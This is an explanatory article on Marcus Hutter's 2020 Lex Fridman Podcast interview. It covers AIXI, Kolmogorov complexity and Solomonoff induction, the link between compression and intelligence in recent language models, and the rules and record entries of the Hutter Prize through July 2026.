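# Marcus Hutter on the Lex Fridman Podcast (2020): compression, the Hutter Prize and the arrival of AGI

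## The interview and the theory it rests on

Marcus Hutter is a computer scientist with a doctorate in physics who devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal intelligent agent. He also runs the Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing an extract of Wikipedia. On 26 February 2020, Lex Fridman released a 100-minute conversation with him as episode 75 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Marcus Hutter* (2020). Hutter was then a senior research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and a professor at the Australian National University. He had moved to DeepMind in 2019, according to his site, *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*. He had worked on the mathematics of learning and decision-making since 2000, first at the Swiss institute IDSIA and then in Canberra.

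Fridman asked about many topics, including whether the universe is a computer, consciousness, the source of an agent's rewards and Hutter's favourite books, but most of the first hour was about the theory behind AIXI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs well across a wide range of tasks, at human level or above. Hutter said that usage varies and that some people reserve the term for superhuman systems. He believed AGI was possible but gave no year or probability for its arrival. Fridman described the Hutter Prize for a little over a minute in his introduction, but neither man mentioned it in the conversation itself.

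Near the end of the interview, Hutter explained where AIXI came from. While working for a software company, he had developed a method of image interpolation, which fills in the detail between the pixels of a picture, and he began to wonder what the best possible method would be. He decided to look for the simplest picture that reproduces the original when coarsened. This required a measure of simplicity. He came up with one himself, guessed correctly that others had done so before him, and saw that it would fit with the decision theory he already knew.

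### Simplicity as the length of a program

Occam's razor is the rule that, of two theories that describe the data equally well, one should choose the simpler. Hutter called it probably the most important principle in science. When Fridman asked why the simpler theory should be likelier to be right, Hutter replied that one can either accept the razor as a rule that happens to have worked, or assume that simple rules govern the world and then prove that the razor is, in a certain sense, the best anyone can do. As evidence for that assumption, he cited physics, where a few compact equations cover almost everything observable. He granted that the argument is somewhat circular, since he also used the razor to dismiss the possibility of messier parts of the universe.

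Applying the razor requires a way to measure simplicity. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) shows why with a question from an intelligence test: what follows 2, 4, 6, 8? Almost everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, then 58 for k = 5. Both rules fit the data, but people prefer "add two" because it is shorter.

Kolmogorov complexity makes "shorter" exact. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data:

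$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $x$ is the data, $p$ a program, $\ell(p)$ its length and $U$ a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. Hutter explained the idea to Fridman using a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that unpacks itself without outside software. The size of the smallest possible self-extracting archive for a file is the file's Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a very low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long string of coin flips almost always has a complexity close to its own length. The choice of machine matters little for long strings because a program that makes one machine imitate another has a fixed length, so switching machines adds at most that many bits.

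Hutter asked Fridman to imagine a library of every possible 500-page book. By this measure, the library contains almost no information, because a very short program could generate all of it, while an ordinary library, a small selection from it, contains a great deal. He thinks the universe may be similar, with a short description for the whole and a long one for Earth.

Solomonoff induction, named after the American researcher Ray Solomonoff, uses the measure to make predictions. Suppose the data are a hundred ones in a row. One program that fits is a loop that prints "1" for ever. Another program that fits prints a hundred ones and then a hundred zeros, but it is longer because it has to store the number 100. The crude version of the method takes the shortest program that fits and keeps running it to get the next digit, which is a one.

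The full version follows a maxim of the Greek philosopher Epicurus, to keep every hypothesis that agrees with the evidence. It gives each program a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so every extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program starts with 1/1,024 and a 13-bit program with 1/8,192, so the shorter one counts eight times as much. If the endless loop took 10 bits, the program that switches to zeros took 13, and no others fitted, the method would predict a one with probability 8/9 and a zero with probability 1/9. If the next digit is a one, the method drops the 13-bit program because it predicted a zero.

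The same method also handles random data. Some of the hypotheses assign probabilities, and each gains or loses weight depending on how probable it made the observed data. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the method learns to give heads a probability of 60 per cent. For a fair coin, it can only give a probability of 50 per cent. If the data do contain a pattern, Solomonoff induction finds it, and mathematicians can prove limits on how many errors it makes. Hutter told Fridman that he saw no difference between compression, understanding and prediction. His argument for compression as a route to intelligence also rests on this view.

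### A definition of intelligence

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter defined intelligence by results, which prediction alone does not produce. In the definition he developed with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to perform well in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts and observes, and "perform well" can be replaced with "achieve goals". The width of the range separates general from narrow intelligence. Fridman objected that trees may outlast humanity. Hutter replied that a little air pollution kills trees, while people build houses and filters.

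Legg and Hutter had turned the sentence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The score $\Upsilon$ of an agent $\pi$ is a weighted sum of the expected total reward $V$ it earns in each environment $\mu$. The sum covers $E$, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Simpler environments count for more, by the same halving rule as before. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and the machine can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward scores higher.

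Hutter's boldest claim about the definition is that it leaves nothing out. He argued that it need not mention creativity, memory, planning or knowledge because an agent needs all of them to do well across many environments, so they follow from it. This is persuasive for planning and knowledge but less so for creativity. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter considered such traits one at a time for AIXI and was more careful than he was with Fridman. Planning is built directly into the model, and knowledge is contained in the programs it learns. He expected AIXI to be creative because creative people tend to succeed, but he conceded that nobody had yet proved that it would be or even produced an example.

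The halving rule has critics as well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the formula. This objection is fundamental because the infinite sum has no meaning without some weighting, and a different weighting could rank the same agents differently.

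### AIXI: prediction, then planning

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on this measure. Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and explained it to Fridman as a combination of two parts.

AIXI makes predictions using Solomonoff induction, with one change. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, unlike a weather forecaster's guesses, which do not affect the weather. So AIXI predicts each observation from its whole history of observations and actions.

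Hutter used chess to explain the planning part of AIXI. In theory, everyone knows how to play perfect chess using the minimax strategy. You choose the move that is best for you, assuming that your opponent will answer with the move that is worst for you, that you will then reply with your best, and so on to the end of the game. You find that move by working back from the final positions. But most of the world isn't an opponent, so Hutter replaced the opponent's worst reply with an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. In backgammon, the player can calculate those probabilities from the dice. When the probabilities are unknown, such as whether the driver in front will brake, AIXI uses those from Solomonoff induction.

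Hutter wrote the result in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

- $k$ is the present step and $m$ the last step of the agent's life.
- $a$ is an action, $o$ an observation and $r$ a reward, each with the number of its step.
- $q$ is a program that might be the world. It takes in the agent's actions and puts out observations and rewards.
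- $U$ is the universal Turing machine that runs $q$, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits.
- $\max$ picks the action with the highest value, $\sum$ adds up over the possibilities, and $\arg\max$ returns the best action itself instead of its value.

The line is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that agree with both the agent's history so far and one imagined future. The total measures how plausible that future is. The square brackets hold the reward the agent would earn in it. The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs represent the chess calculation, in which the agent picks its best action, averages over what the world may do, and picks its best action after that. The agent takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens, discards the programs that predicted wrongly and calculates again.

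A small example shows how the parts work together. Suppose two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 13, so that their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. In both worlds, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1. The right button gives 0 in the likelier world and 6 in the other. With one step left, AIXI presses left, because a certain reward of 1 is better than an expected 6/9. With two steps left, it presses right first. If the reward is 0, it has learned which world it is in and presses left next, for a total of 1. If the reward is 6, it presses right again, for a total of 12. The average total is 20/9, or about 2.2, while pressing left twice gives only 2. Hutter stressed to Fridman that useful curiosity arises this way, from learning combined with long-range planning, without a separate instruction to experiment.

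### What "optimal" means, and why nobody can run it

Hutter told Fridman that he had proved AIXI to be the most intelligent agent anybody could "build", speaking the quotation marks aloud. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter and Legg co-wrote, makes the precise, narrower claim that no other agent earns a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, when simple environments count for more. A specialist may do better in any one environment. The Legg–Hutter score uses the same average, so AIXI ranks first on it by definition.

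Hutter also said that AIXI has no parameters to adjust, but its equation contains two, the lifetime $m$ and the machine $U$. The choice of $U$ determines the starting weights. It matters little for pure prediction, because enough data will outweigh a poor starting point. It matters more for an agent, which sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. If the starting weights make a safe action look disastrous, the agent may never try it and so never learn that it is safe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that, for some starting weights, AIXI never comes to act optimally in every computable environment, contrary to what researchers had conjectured. Hutter helped to show this in 2015 work with Jan Leike, but he did not mention it to Fridman. He said only that many of the results about planning hold in the long run, with no guarantee of how long that is.

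Part of the difficulty is that AIXI assumes so little. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that an agent meant for every environment cannot use the usual simplifications, such as the Markov property, which says that the present observation contains everything relevant about the past. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter gave the example of a different assumption, that an agent can recover from any mistake, which is false because a second of inattention in a fast car can do irreversible harm.

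Fridman asked which part of AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it exactly, and Hutter answered that it is the Solomonoff part. The difficulty is in finding the shortest program that reproduces the data. One can run all programs side by side, giving each a share of the computer's time, and note which of them reproduce the data. This turns up shorter and shorter programs, but an even shorter one may still be running, and no general method can tell whether it will ever finish. The search does eventually reach the shortest program, but there is no general way to confirm that it has. AIXI's weights are uncomputable for the same reason. A computer can keep getting closer to them, but there is no general way to tell how close it is. Planning is computable, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead.

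Hutter had already called this the model's major drawback in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000). He offered a limited version that considers only programs up to a length $l$ and a running time $t$. Its computation time is on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, which is about 10³⁰ times $t$ even for programs of 100 bits. Later approximations kept less of the theory but could play simple games.

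A separate problem would remain even with unlimited computing power. AIXI can model only computable worlds, and it is not itself computable, so its models cannot include AIXI as part of the world it acts in. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings and point to a 2025 extension that addresses it.

In the last minutes of the interview, Fridman asked Hutter which day of the future he would like to live. Hutter chose the day he solves AGI in practice, adding that with AIXI he had already solved it in theory. He meant "solved" roughly as minimax solves chess. The equation fully specifies the best action but leaves open how to find it. The comparison is somewhat generous to AIXI, because a big enough computer could finish calculating perfect chess, while no computer of any size could finish AIXI's calculation. Some critics go further and define intelligence as the skill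 of deciding well with limited time and memory, in which case AIXI leaves out the actual problem. Hutter told Fridman that a definition including those limits would be more useful than his, but that nobody had yet found one that was even halfway satisfactory.

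## Compression as a route to intelligence

Hutter's remark on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he saw no difference "between compression, understanding and prediction" was not a full argument, but the interview and his written answers about the Hutter Prize supply one with four premises:

1. Predicting data well and compressing it well are the same task.
2. A short description of data amounts to an understanding of it.
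3. Acting well requires good prediction plus planning.
4. Compressors that run on real computers can get close enough to the ideal one to be useful.

Only the first of these is a mathematical result. The rest are claims about understanding, agents and computers, and most of the evidence about them appeared after the interview.

### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely symbols and long codes to unlikely ones. If a model gives the next symbol a probability $p$, the ideal code for it is $-\log_2 p$ bits long. A symbol with probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, one with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one with probability 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. The cost of a whole text is the sum over its symbols:

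$$L(x_1 \ldots x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$$

No file can hold 0.15 of a bit, so a coder that encoded each symbol separately would waste space. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids this by turning the whole text into a single number. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), which Hutter co-wrote, illustrates the method with the string AIXI. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first letter a slice as wide as its probability. A has a probability of 0.45 and gets the slice from 0 to 0.45. After an A, the letter I has a probability of 0.6, so it gets 60 per cent of that slice, from 0.09 to 0.36. Each further letter narrows the slice, and the final width is the product of all the probabilities. The compressed file is a binary number that identifies the final slice, which takes seven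 digits in this example. With exact arithmetic, its length is within two bits of the ideal sum. Anyone with the same model can repeat the slicing to recover the text.

A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. With gzip, a common file compressor, you can add each possible next character to a text in turn and compress the result. Every extra bit in the compressed file halves the probability of that character. Delétang and colleagues used this method to make gzip continue half-finished images, although the results were mostly noise.

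Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale, as 2 raised to the power of the average number of bits per symbol. The three symbols above take 7.8 bits together, or 2.6 bits each, which gives a perplexity of about 6. On average, the model was as uncertain as it would be with six equally likely options. In a language model the symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and researchers often report the average itself as "log-perplexity" or "loss". Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict a huge body of text, minimises this average, so anyone who pretrains a language model is training a compressor, even if they never compress a file with it.

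This calculation leaves out the size of the model, which the recipient needs to decode the file. Delétang and colleagues measured the effect of including it by compressing a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech with standard compressors and with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

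| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG, designed for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, designed for audio | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small neural network trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, counting the model itself | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, even though its training data was almost entirely text. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech, but the ranking is the same.) It did so by learning the statistics of each sample from the earlier bytes in the same 2,048-byte chunk. The small network could not adapt in this way and made the images more than twice as large. But Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, which makes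 it wholly impractical for storing one gigabyte.

Hutter answers this in the *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* for the Prize, officially called the Human Knowledge Compression Contest. The compressor can start with an untrained network, predict the next piece of text, encode it, train on it and move on. The decoder starts with the same untrained network and repeats the training as it recovers the text. The file therefore needs the short code that sets up the network, but none of the learned parameters. Very large networks have reached record-low code lengths on the Prize's data this way, although they run too slowly to compete for it. This reply works and preserves the equivalence between prediction and compression, but it saves storage by using more computing time.

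### Does a short description amount to understanding?

Hutter's example is a string of a thousand digits that begins 14159. Someone who sees only noise cannot compress the string and has to guess the next digit, but someone who recognises the decimals of π can replace the string with a short program that also gives the next digit.

Hutter's example for language is a Wikipedia paragraph about web documents, with twelve words removed. A reader who knows no English can fill a few gaps by matching patterns, since "HTML" and "XML" appear elsewhere in front of "documents". A reader who knows English can also fill the gap in "there are ... types", because the sentence goes on to list two. An expert in markup languages can fill nearly all the gaps. The more a reader understands, the more words one can delete without losing anything. Hutter concludes that if a program restores text as well as a person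 does, it should count as understanding the text equally well.

A sceptic can point out that gzip shrinks Wikipedia to a third of its size by spotting repeated strings, which nobody would call understanding. Hutter can accept this, because he needs only the claim that the easy savings run out and that further ones require grammar, then facts, then reasoning. Memorising the text doesn't help either if the score includes the model. The total to minimise is

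$$L(M) + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(X \mid M)}$$

where $L(M)$ is the length of the model $M$ and $P(X \mid M)$ is the probability it gives to the data $X$. A model that simply contains the text makes the second term zero, but is itself as long as the text. A model that treats every string as equally likely is very short, but then the second term is as long as the text. A good model lies somewhere between these extremes.

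Another complaint is that exact compression requires effort to encode misprints and other noise, which human brains ignore. Hutter replies that all compressors have to encode the same noise, and that it is not always obvious what counts as noise. Someone who swaps y and z may be using a keyboard from a particular country, and a compressor that links such slips to the subject of the article has found a real pattern.

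A harder problem is that bits do not measure importance. Suppose a model learns to solve a difficult problem and raises the probability of the correct final answer from 0.01 to 0.9, which saves 6.5 bits. Another model could save as much by predicting each of a thousand ordinary words slightly better, saving 0.0065 bits per word. The two models would have equal scores but very different abilities. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Hutter made a claim about it in the interview.

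### Does better compression go with better performance?

About 34 minutes in, Hutter told Fridman that language researchers rank their systems by perplexity because compressing well correlates strongly with performing well on the task at hand. He called the correlation "not perfect" but good enough for an intermediate aim.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, using 31 public language models from many organisations. They measured how many bits each model needed per character of web text, computer code and mathematics papers, all recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them. They used characters because models differ in how they split text into tokens. They then compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Average score and bits per character had a correlation of −0.93,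 where −1 would be a perfect straight line, and a model's score was typically about 3 percentage points from the fitted line.

The fit depended on the text being compressed, and the correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of general web pages. They also left Alibaba's three Qwen models out of the mathematics analysis, because these scored better than their compression predicted and seemed to have been trained on benchmark questions. Excluding them was reasonable because a separate test had detected the leak, but the case shows how easily a benchmark score can rise without better compression. The correlation also doesn't prove that compression causes ability, because a larger model with more training data tends to improve at both.

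More importantly, all 31 were base models, which have been through pretraining only. Huang and colleagues justified this partly by the common belief, now hard to defend, that later training leaves a model's intelligence roughly fixed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards to do things such as solve science problems and write code. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

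In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), takes a position close to Hutter's. He describes most AI methods as ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. He proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers and published OpenAI's own figures. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main ones. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the tokens are comparable, the last model would compress the same material into 23 per cent fewer bits than GPT-3.5.

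METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record, which covers 13 models tested on OpenAI's own unpublished code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve. The reason for the sudden change is less clear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so the gains from two years of ordinary research arrived at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI took the measurements.

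In the same record, models became much more capable with little change in perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to models that reason step by step. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

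Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models with public parameters and equal perplexity, capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as it did for the best open models overall (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, with OpenAI's perplexity improving much faster than before while two broad indices of capability stayed on their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning before an answer.

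Hutter's description of the correlation as imperfect but useful has therefore held up well for comparisons between base models. Perplexity now misses too much to be a good measure of finished systems, and it is a poor predictor of what a model will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

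### From prediction to action

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 fits Hutter's theory better than it fits the view that intelligence is only compression, because AIXI consists of a predictor and a planner. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he argued that an agent must predict the effects of its actions to choose between them, but that prediction "is not all we want to do". He was less careful on the Prize's website, where one answer states that "Lossless compression implies AI". By his own theory, a perfect compressor would also need goals and a planner to be an agent.

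Predicting what experts write may go some way towards acting like an expert without planning, since Delétang and colleagues note that better predictors usually write better text. But a model that acts has to continue from its own output, and they also note that good compression does not guarantee good continuations, because small errors accumulate. When Chinchilla completed rows of pixels, the results began plausibly and got worse with length. Imitation also offers no way to choose between courses of action that nobody has written about.

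Hutter told Fridman that he, Joel Veness and others had tried to implement both halves of AIXI on a real computer. They replaced Solomonoff induction with context tree weighting, a compression method that mixes the predictions of many simple models. Each model predicts from a different stretch of the most recent symbols, and those with simpler structures start with more weight. Like Solomonoff induction, the method averages over explanations and gives more weight to short ones, but it uses a class of models small enough for the average to be calculated.

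For planning, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which had transformed computer Go from 2006 onward. The program samples some possible futures rather than examining all of them. It mostly samples actions that have gone well so far, but still tries neglected ones in case they are better. The same agent learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker without being modified or told the rules. Hutter called these toy problems and attributed the modest results to the agent's generality. The results show that the design works, but give little indication of whether it could scale.

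The recipe behind current language models has the same two ingredients in a different arrangement.

| | AIXI | Game-playing approximation | Current language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | All programs, weighted by length | Context tree weighting | Neural network pretrained on text |
| Choice of action | Search through all futures | Search through sampled futures | Habits learned from reward, often with written reasoning |
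| Experience | Its own actions and their results | Its own actions and their results | Mostly other people's text, then its own attempts |
| Memory | Entire history | Recent symbols | Learned parameters and a limited window of recent text |

Language models match Hutter's ideas most closely in pretraining, whose objective is exactly compression. They also use long histories, as Hutter thought an agent must. He told Fridman that it was "absolutely crucial" to drop the assumption that only the latest observation matters, and gave the example of needing to remember years later that a street is dangerous.

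The main difference is that AIXI leaves its predictor intact and consults it to compare possible actions, while reinforcement learning changes the network itself so that it produces rewarded answers instead of likely ones. Huang and colleagues excluded models trained this way because they no longer predict arbitrary text and so are not general compressors. Written reasoning partly serves as a search, but it comes from the same network, and Pachocki notes in his post that it does not lower perplexity. The labs' success therefore supports Hutter's view that an agent needs something in addition to prediction, but it is weaker evidence for AIXI's way of combining the two.

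### How much do computing limits matter?

Hutter raised a difficulty for the idea that practical compressors can approach the ideal. A short program can produce a sequence that looks random, and researchers can prove, under standard assumptions about which calculations are hard, that no fast algorithm will detect the pattern. The ideal compressor would reduce such a sequence to a few lines, but no practical compressor could shorten it. Practical compression therefore works only if the world has patterns that fast algorithms can detect. Hutter found it surprising that physicists had discovered the rules of the universe, and remarked that it could have been different. Language models are further evidence that much of what people write about has structure that a feasible amount of computing can find.

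When Fridman asked about limited time and resources, Hutter acknowledged the criticism that AIXI "ignores computation completely" but defended the theory. He said physicists accept theories that are harder and harder to calculate with, and treat the difficulty as a nuisance, while philosophers who write about induction hardly ever ask how long an answer takes to compute. If AI belonged to philosophy departments, he suggested, people would worry much less about computation. He thought researchers should first work out what intelligence is without computational limits, then try to add them.

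The comparison with physics is only partly convincing. A calculation of a planet's motion does not have to finish before the planet moves, but an agent has to act in time. Hutter conceded this a few minutes later, when he said that AIXI makes the best use of data but needs infinite time to produce one action, and "the world continues whether you want it or not". AIXI is optimal only if some outside source supplies the answer within, say, 100 milliseconds.

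Hutter's more modest defence is that AIXI serves as a gold standard. A designer who is unsure how to evaluate or improve a system can look at what AIXI does and find a practical substitute, as he and his colleagues did with context tree weighting. But the theory gives little help in choosing between substitutes, and that choice has turned out to matter enormously. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, who attributes much of the recent acceleration in AI research to getting more out of each unit of computing. AIXI doesn't help with that because it assumes unlimited computing power.

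## The Hutter Prize and its results since 2020

Unlike AIXI, the Hutter Prize strictly limits computing resources. Hutter launched it on 6 August 2006 and runs it with Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, and James Bowery. Contestants try to make the smallest file that reproduces an extract of English Wikipedia exactly. According to the contest's main page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the purpose is to encourage intelligent compressors as a path to AGI. The page contrasts the slippery concept of intelligence with file sizes, which "are hard numbers".

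The original file, enwik8, held 100 megabytes, and the prize fund was €50,000. Hutter kept the file small so that people with ordinary computers could take part. One of the most successful contestants had found a machine with 512 megabytes of memory, but it was a 20-minute bicycle ride away. On 21 February 2020, five days before Fridman released the interview, Hutter raised the fund to €500,000 and replaced the file with enwik9, which holds one gigabyte. He also raised the limits on time, memory and disk space tenfold. Hutter writes in the prize's FAQ that a gigabyte of text holds about as much non-visual information as a typical adult, so human-level understanding may only be possible with a file of that size.

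### What counts and what pays

An entrant submits a compressor that turns enwik9 into a self-extracting archive. The Hutter Prize rules limit each program to 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk, and ban the use of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most neural networks. The time limit is 70,000 hours divided by the machine's score on a standard speed test. One core of the organisers' Intel laptop scores about 1,427, which allows 49 hours.

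The award, in euros, depends on the previous record $L$ and the new total size $S$:

$$\text{Award} = 500{,}000 \times \frac{L - S}{L}$$

The minimum improvement, 1 per cent, wins €5,000. The fund does not shrink after an award, so total winnings could in theory exceed €500,000. Winners must publish their source code, and the public has at least 30 days to check an entry before Hutter pays.

The total $S$ is the size of the compressor plus the size of the archive, which includes the decompressor. For the 2024 winner, fx2-cmix, *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix* (Bowery, 2024) lists a compressor of 441,463 bytes and an archive of 110,351,665 bytes.

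The decompressor's size counts toward an entry's total size. Otherwise, an entrant could hide all of enwik9 in the decompressor and submit an empty archive. A dictionary or the parameters of a trained neural network therefore reduce the total only if they save more bytes than they take up.

The rules count the compressor's size for a related reason. Otherwise, an entrant could use a supercomputer to find a very small archive, put it inside the "compressor" and have the program copy it out. Under the rules, that archive would count twice, once inside the compressor and once as its output.

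### Seven years of records

| Date | Winner | Program | Total bytes | Bits per character | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | phda9 | 116,673,681 | 0.933 | None (starting point) |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | starlit | 115,352,938 | 0.923 | €9,000 |
| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | fast cmix | 114,156,155 | 0.913 | €5,187 |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 0.901 | €6,911 |
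| September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 0.886 | €7,950 |
| June 2026 | Ibrahim Marcouch and Kaido Orav | cmix-lex | 109,671,639 | 0.877 | €5,050 |
| 19 July 2026 | David Freelan | cmix-obias | 108,521,870 | 0.868 | €5,240 |
| 24 July 2026 | Vladimir Ivanov | fx2-cmix-T | 100,424,672 | 0.803 | €37,300 |

Progress was slow at first. Nobody beat the starting point in 2020, so from January 2021 Hutter eased the target by 5,000 bytes a day until someone won. As a result, Margaritov received more than the formula alone would have paid. By September 2024 the record had fallen by 5 per cent in five years. This matched Hutter's forecast in the FAQ of at most 1 per cent a year for the next two decades, although he added that somebody might achieve 20 per cent tomorrow. Six forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were equally cautious. In *hutter compression prize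 before 2026* (2024), their median forecast for the compression factor at the end of 2025 was 9.0, and the actual figure was 9.03.

Then three entries in a month cut the record by a further 9 per cent. Ivanov's entry alone saved 8.10 million bytes, almost as much as the 8.15 million the six earlier winners saved together. The record has now fallen 14 per cent since 2019, or about 2 per cent a year, twice the pace Hutter expected.

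In spring 2026 the Prize's website listed a total payout of €29,945. This covers the first seven awards, including €8,847 for the four on enwik8, but not the €7,950 for fx2-cmix. Adding that award makes the total €37,895, and the three awards of 2026 bring it to €85,485.

### How the winners work

The winning programs come from a family of compressors called PAQ, which predict a file one bit at a time. Many small predictors each look at a different part of the context, such as the last few letters, the current word or the column of a table. Orav's fx-cmix divides most of its contexts among 30 main predictors and has special ones for brackets, quotations and links. A mixer then combines their answers:

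$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that predictor $i$ gives to the next bit being 1, $w_i$ is the predictor's weight and $p$ is the combined probability. Suppose two predictors give 0.9 and 0.6 and have weights of 0.8 and 0.4. The mixer combines these into $p = 0.87$. If the next bit is 1, the mixer raises both weights, but it raises the first by more because that predictor gave 1 a higher probability. If the bit is 0, it lowers both. The decompressor makes the same adjustments as it recovers the file, so the archive does not have to store the weights.

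Many of the gains came from preparing the text. Margaritov's program puts similar articles next to each other so the predictors can use what they have just learned. In *Hutter Prize Entry "STARLIT" Open For Comments*, Margaritov (2021) explained that he described each article by 300 numbers and looked for the shortest route through all of them, a version of the travelling salesman problem. According to the *fx2-cmix* documentation, the 2024 winner added some language processing and a new order of articles.

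Neural networks also play a small part. According to Freelan's notes on *cmix-obias*, he made the program 76 per cent faster and used the time saved to run a larger LSTM, a type of neural network that reads sequences. The correction network he trained in advance takes up only 23,002 bytes.

Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, a lecture by a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, points out that nobody knows whether the winning programs are learning grammar, meaning or just formatting. A model of how the parts of an argument connect takes up space, and it may not save enough bits to offset that. Hutter argues in the FAQ that major progress will come from programs that learn rules from the data, and that such programs will compress other texts well too. He also defends including the quarter of enwik9 that consists of tables, links and markup, because people wrote that as well.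 Fraser's doubt seems stronger for the records up to 2024, since a carefully chosen order of articles helps only with this one file. Running the winning programs on a different gigabyte of text would show how much of their performance carries over.

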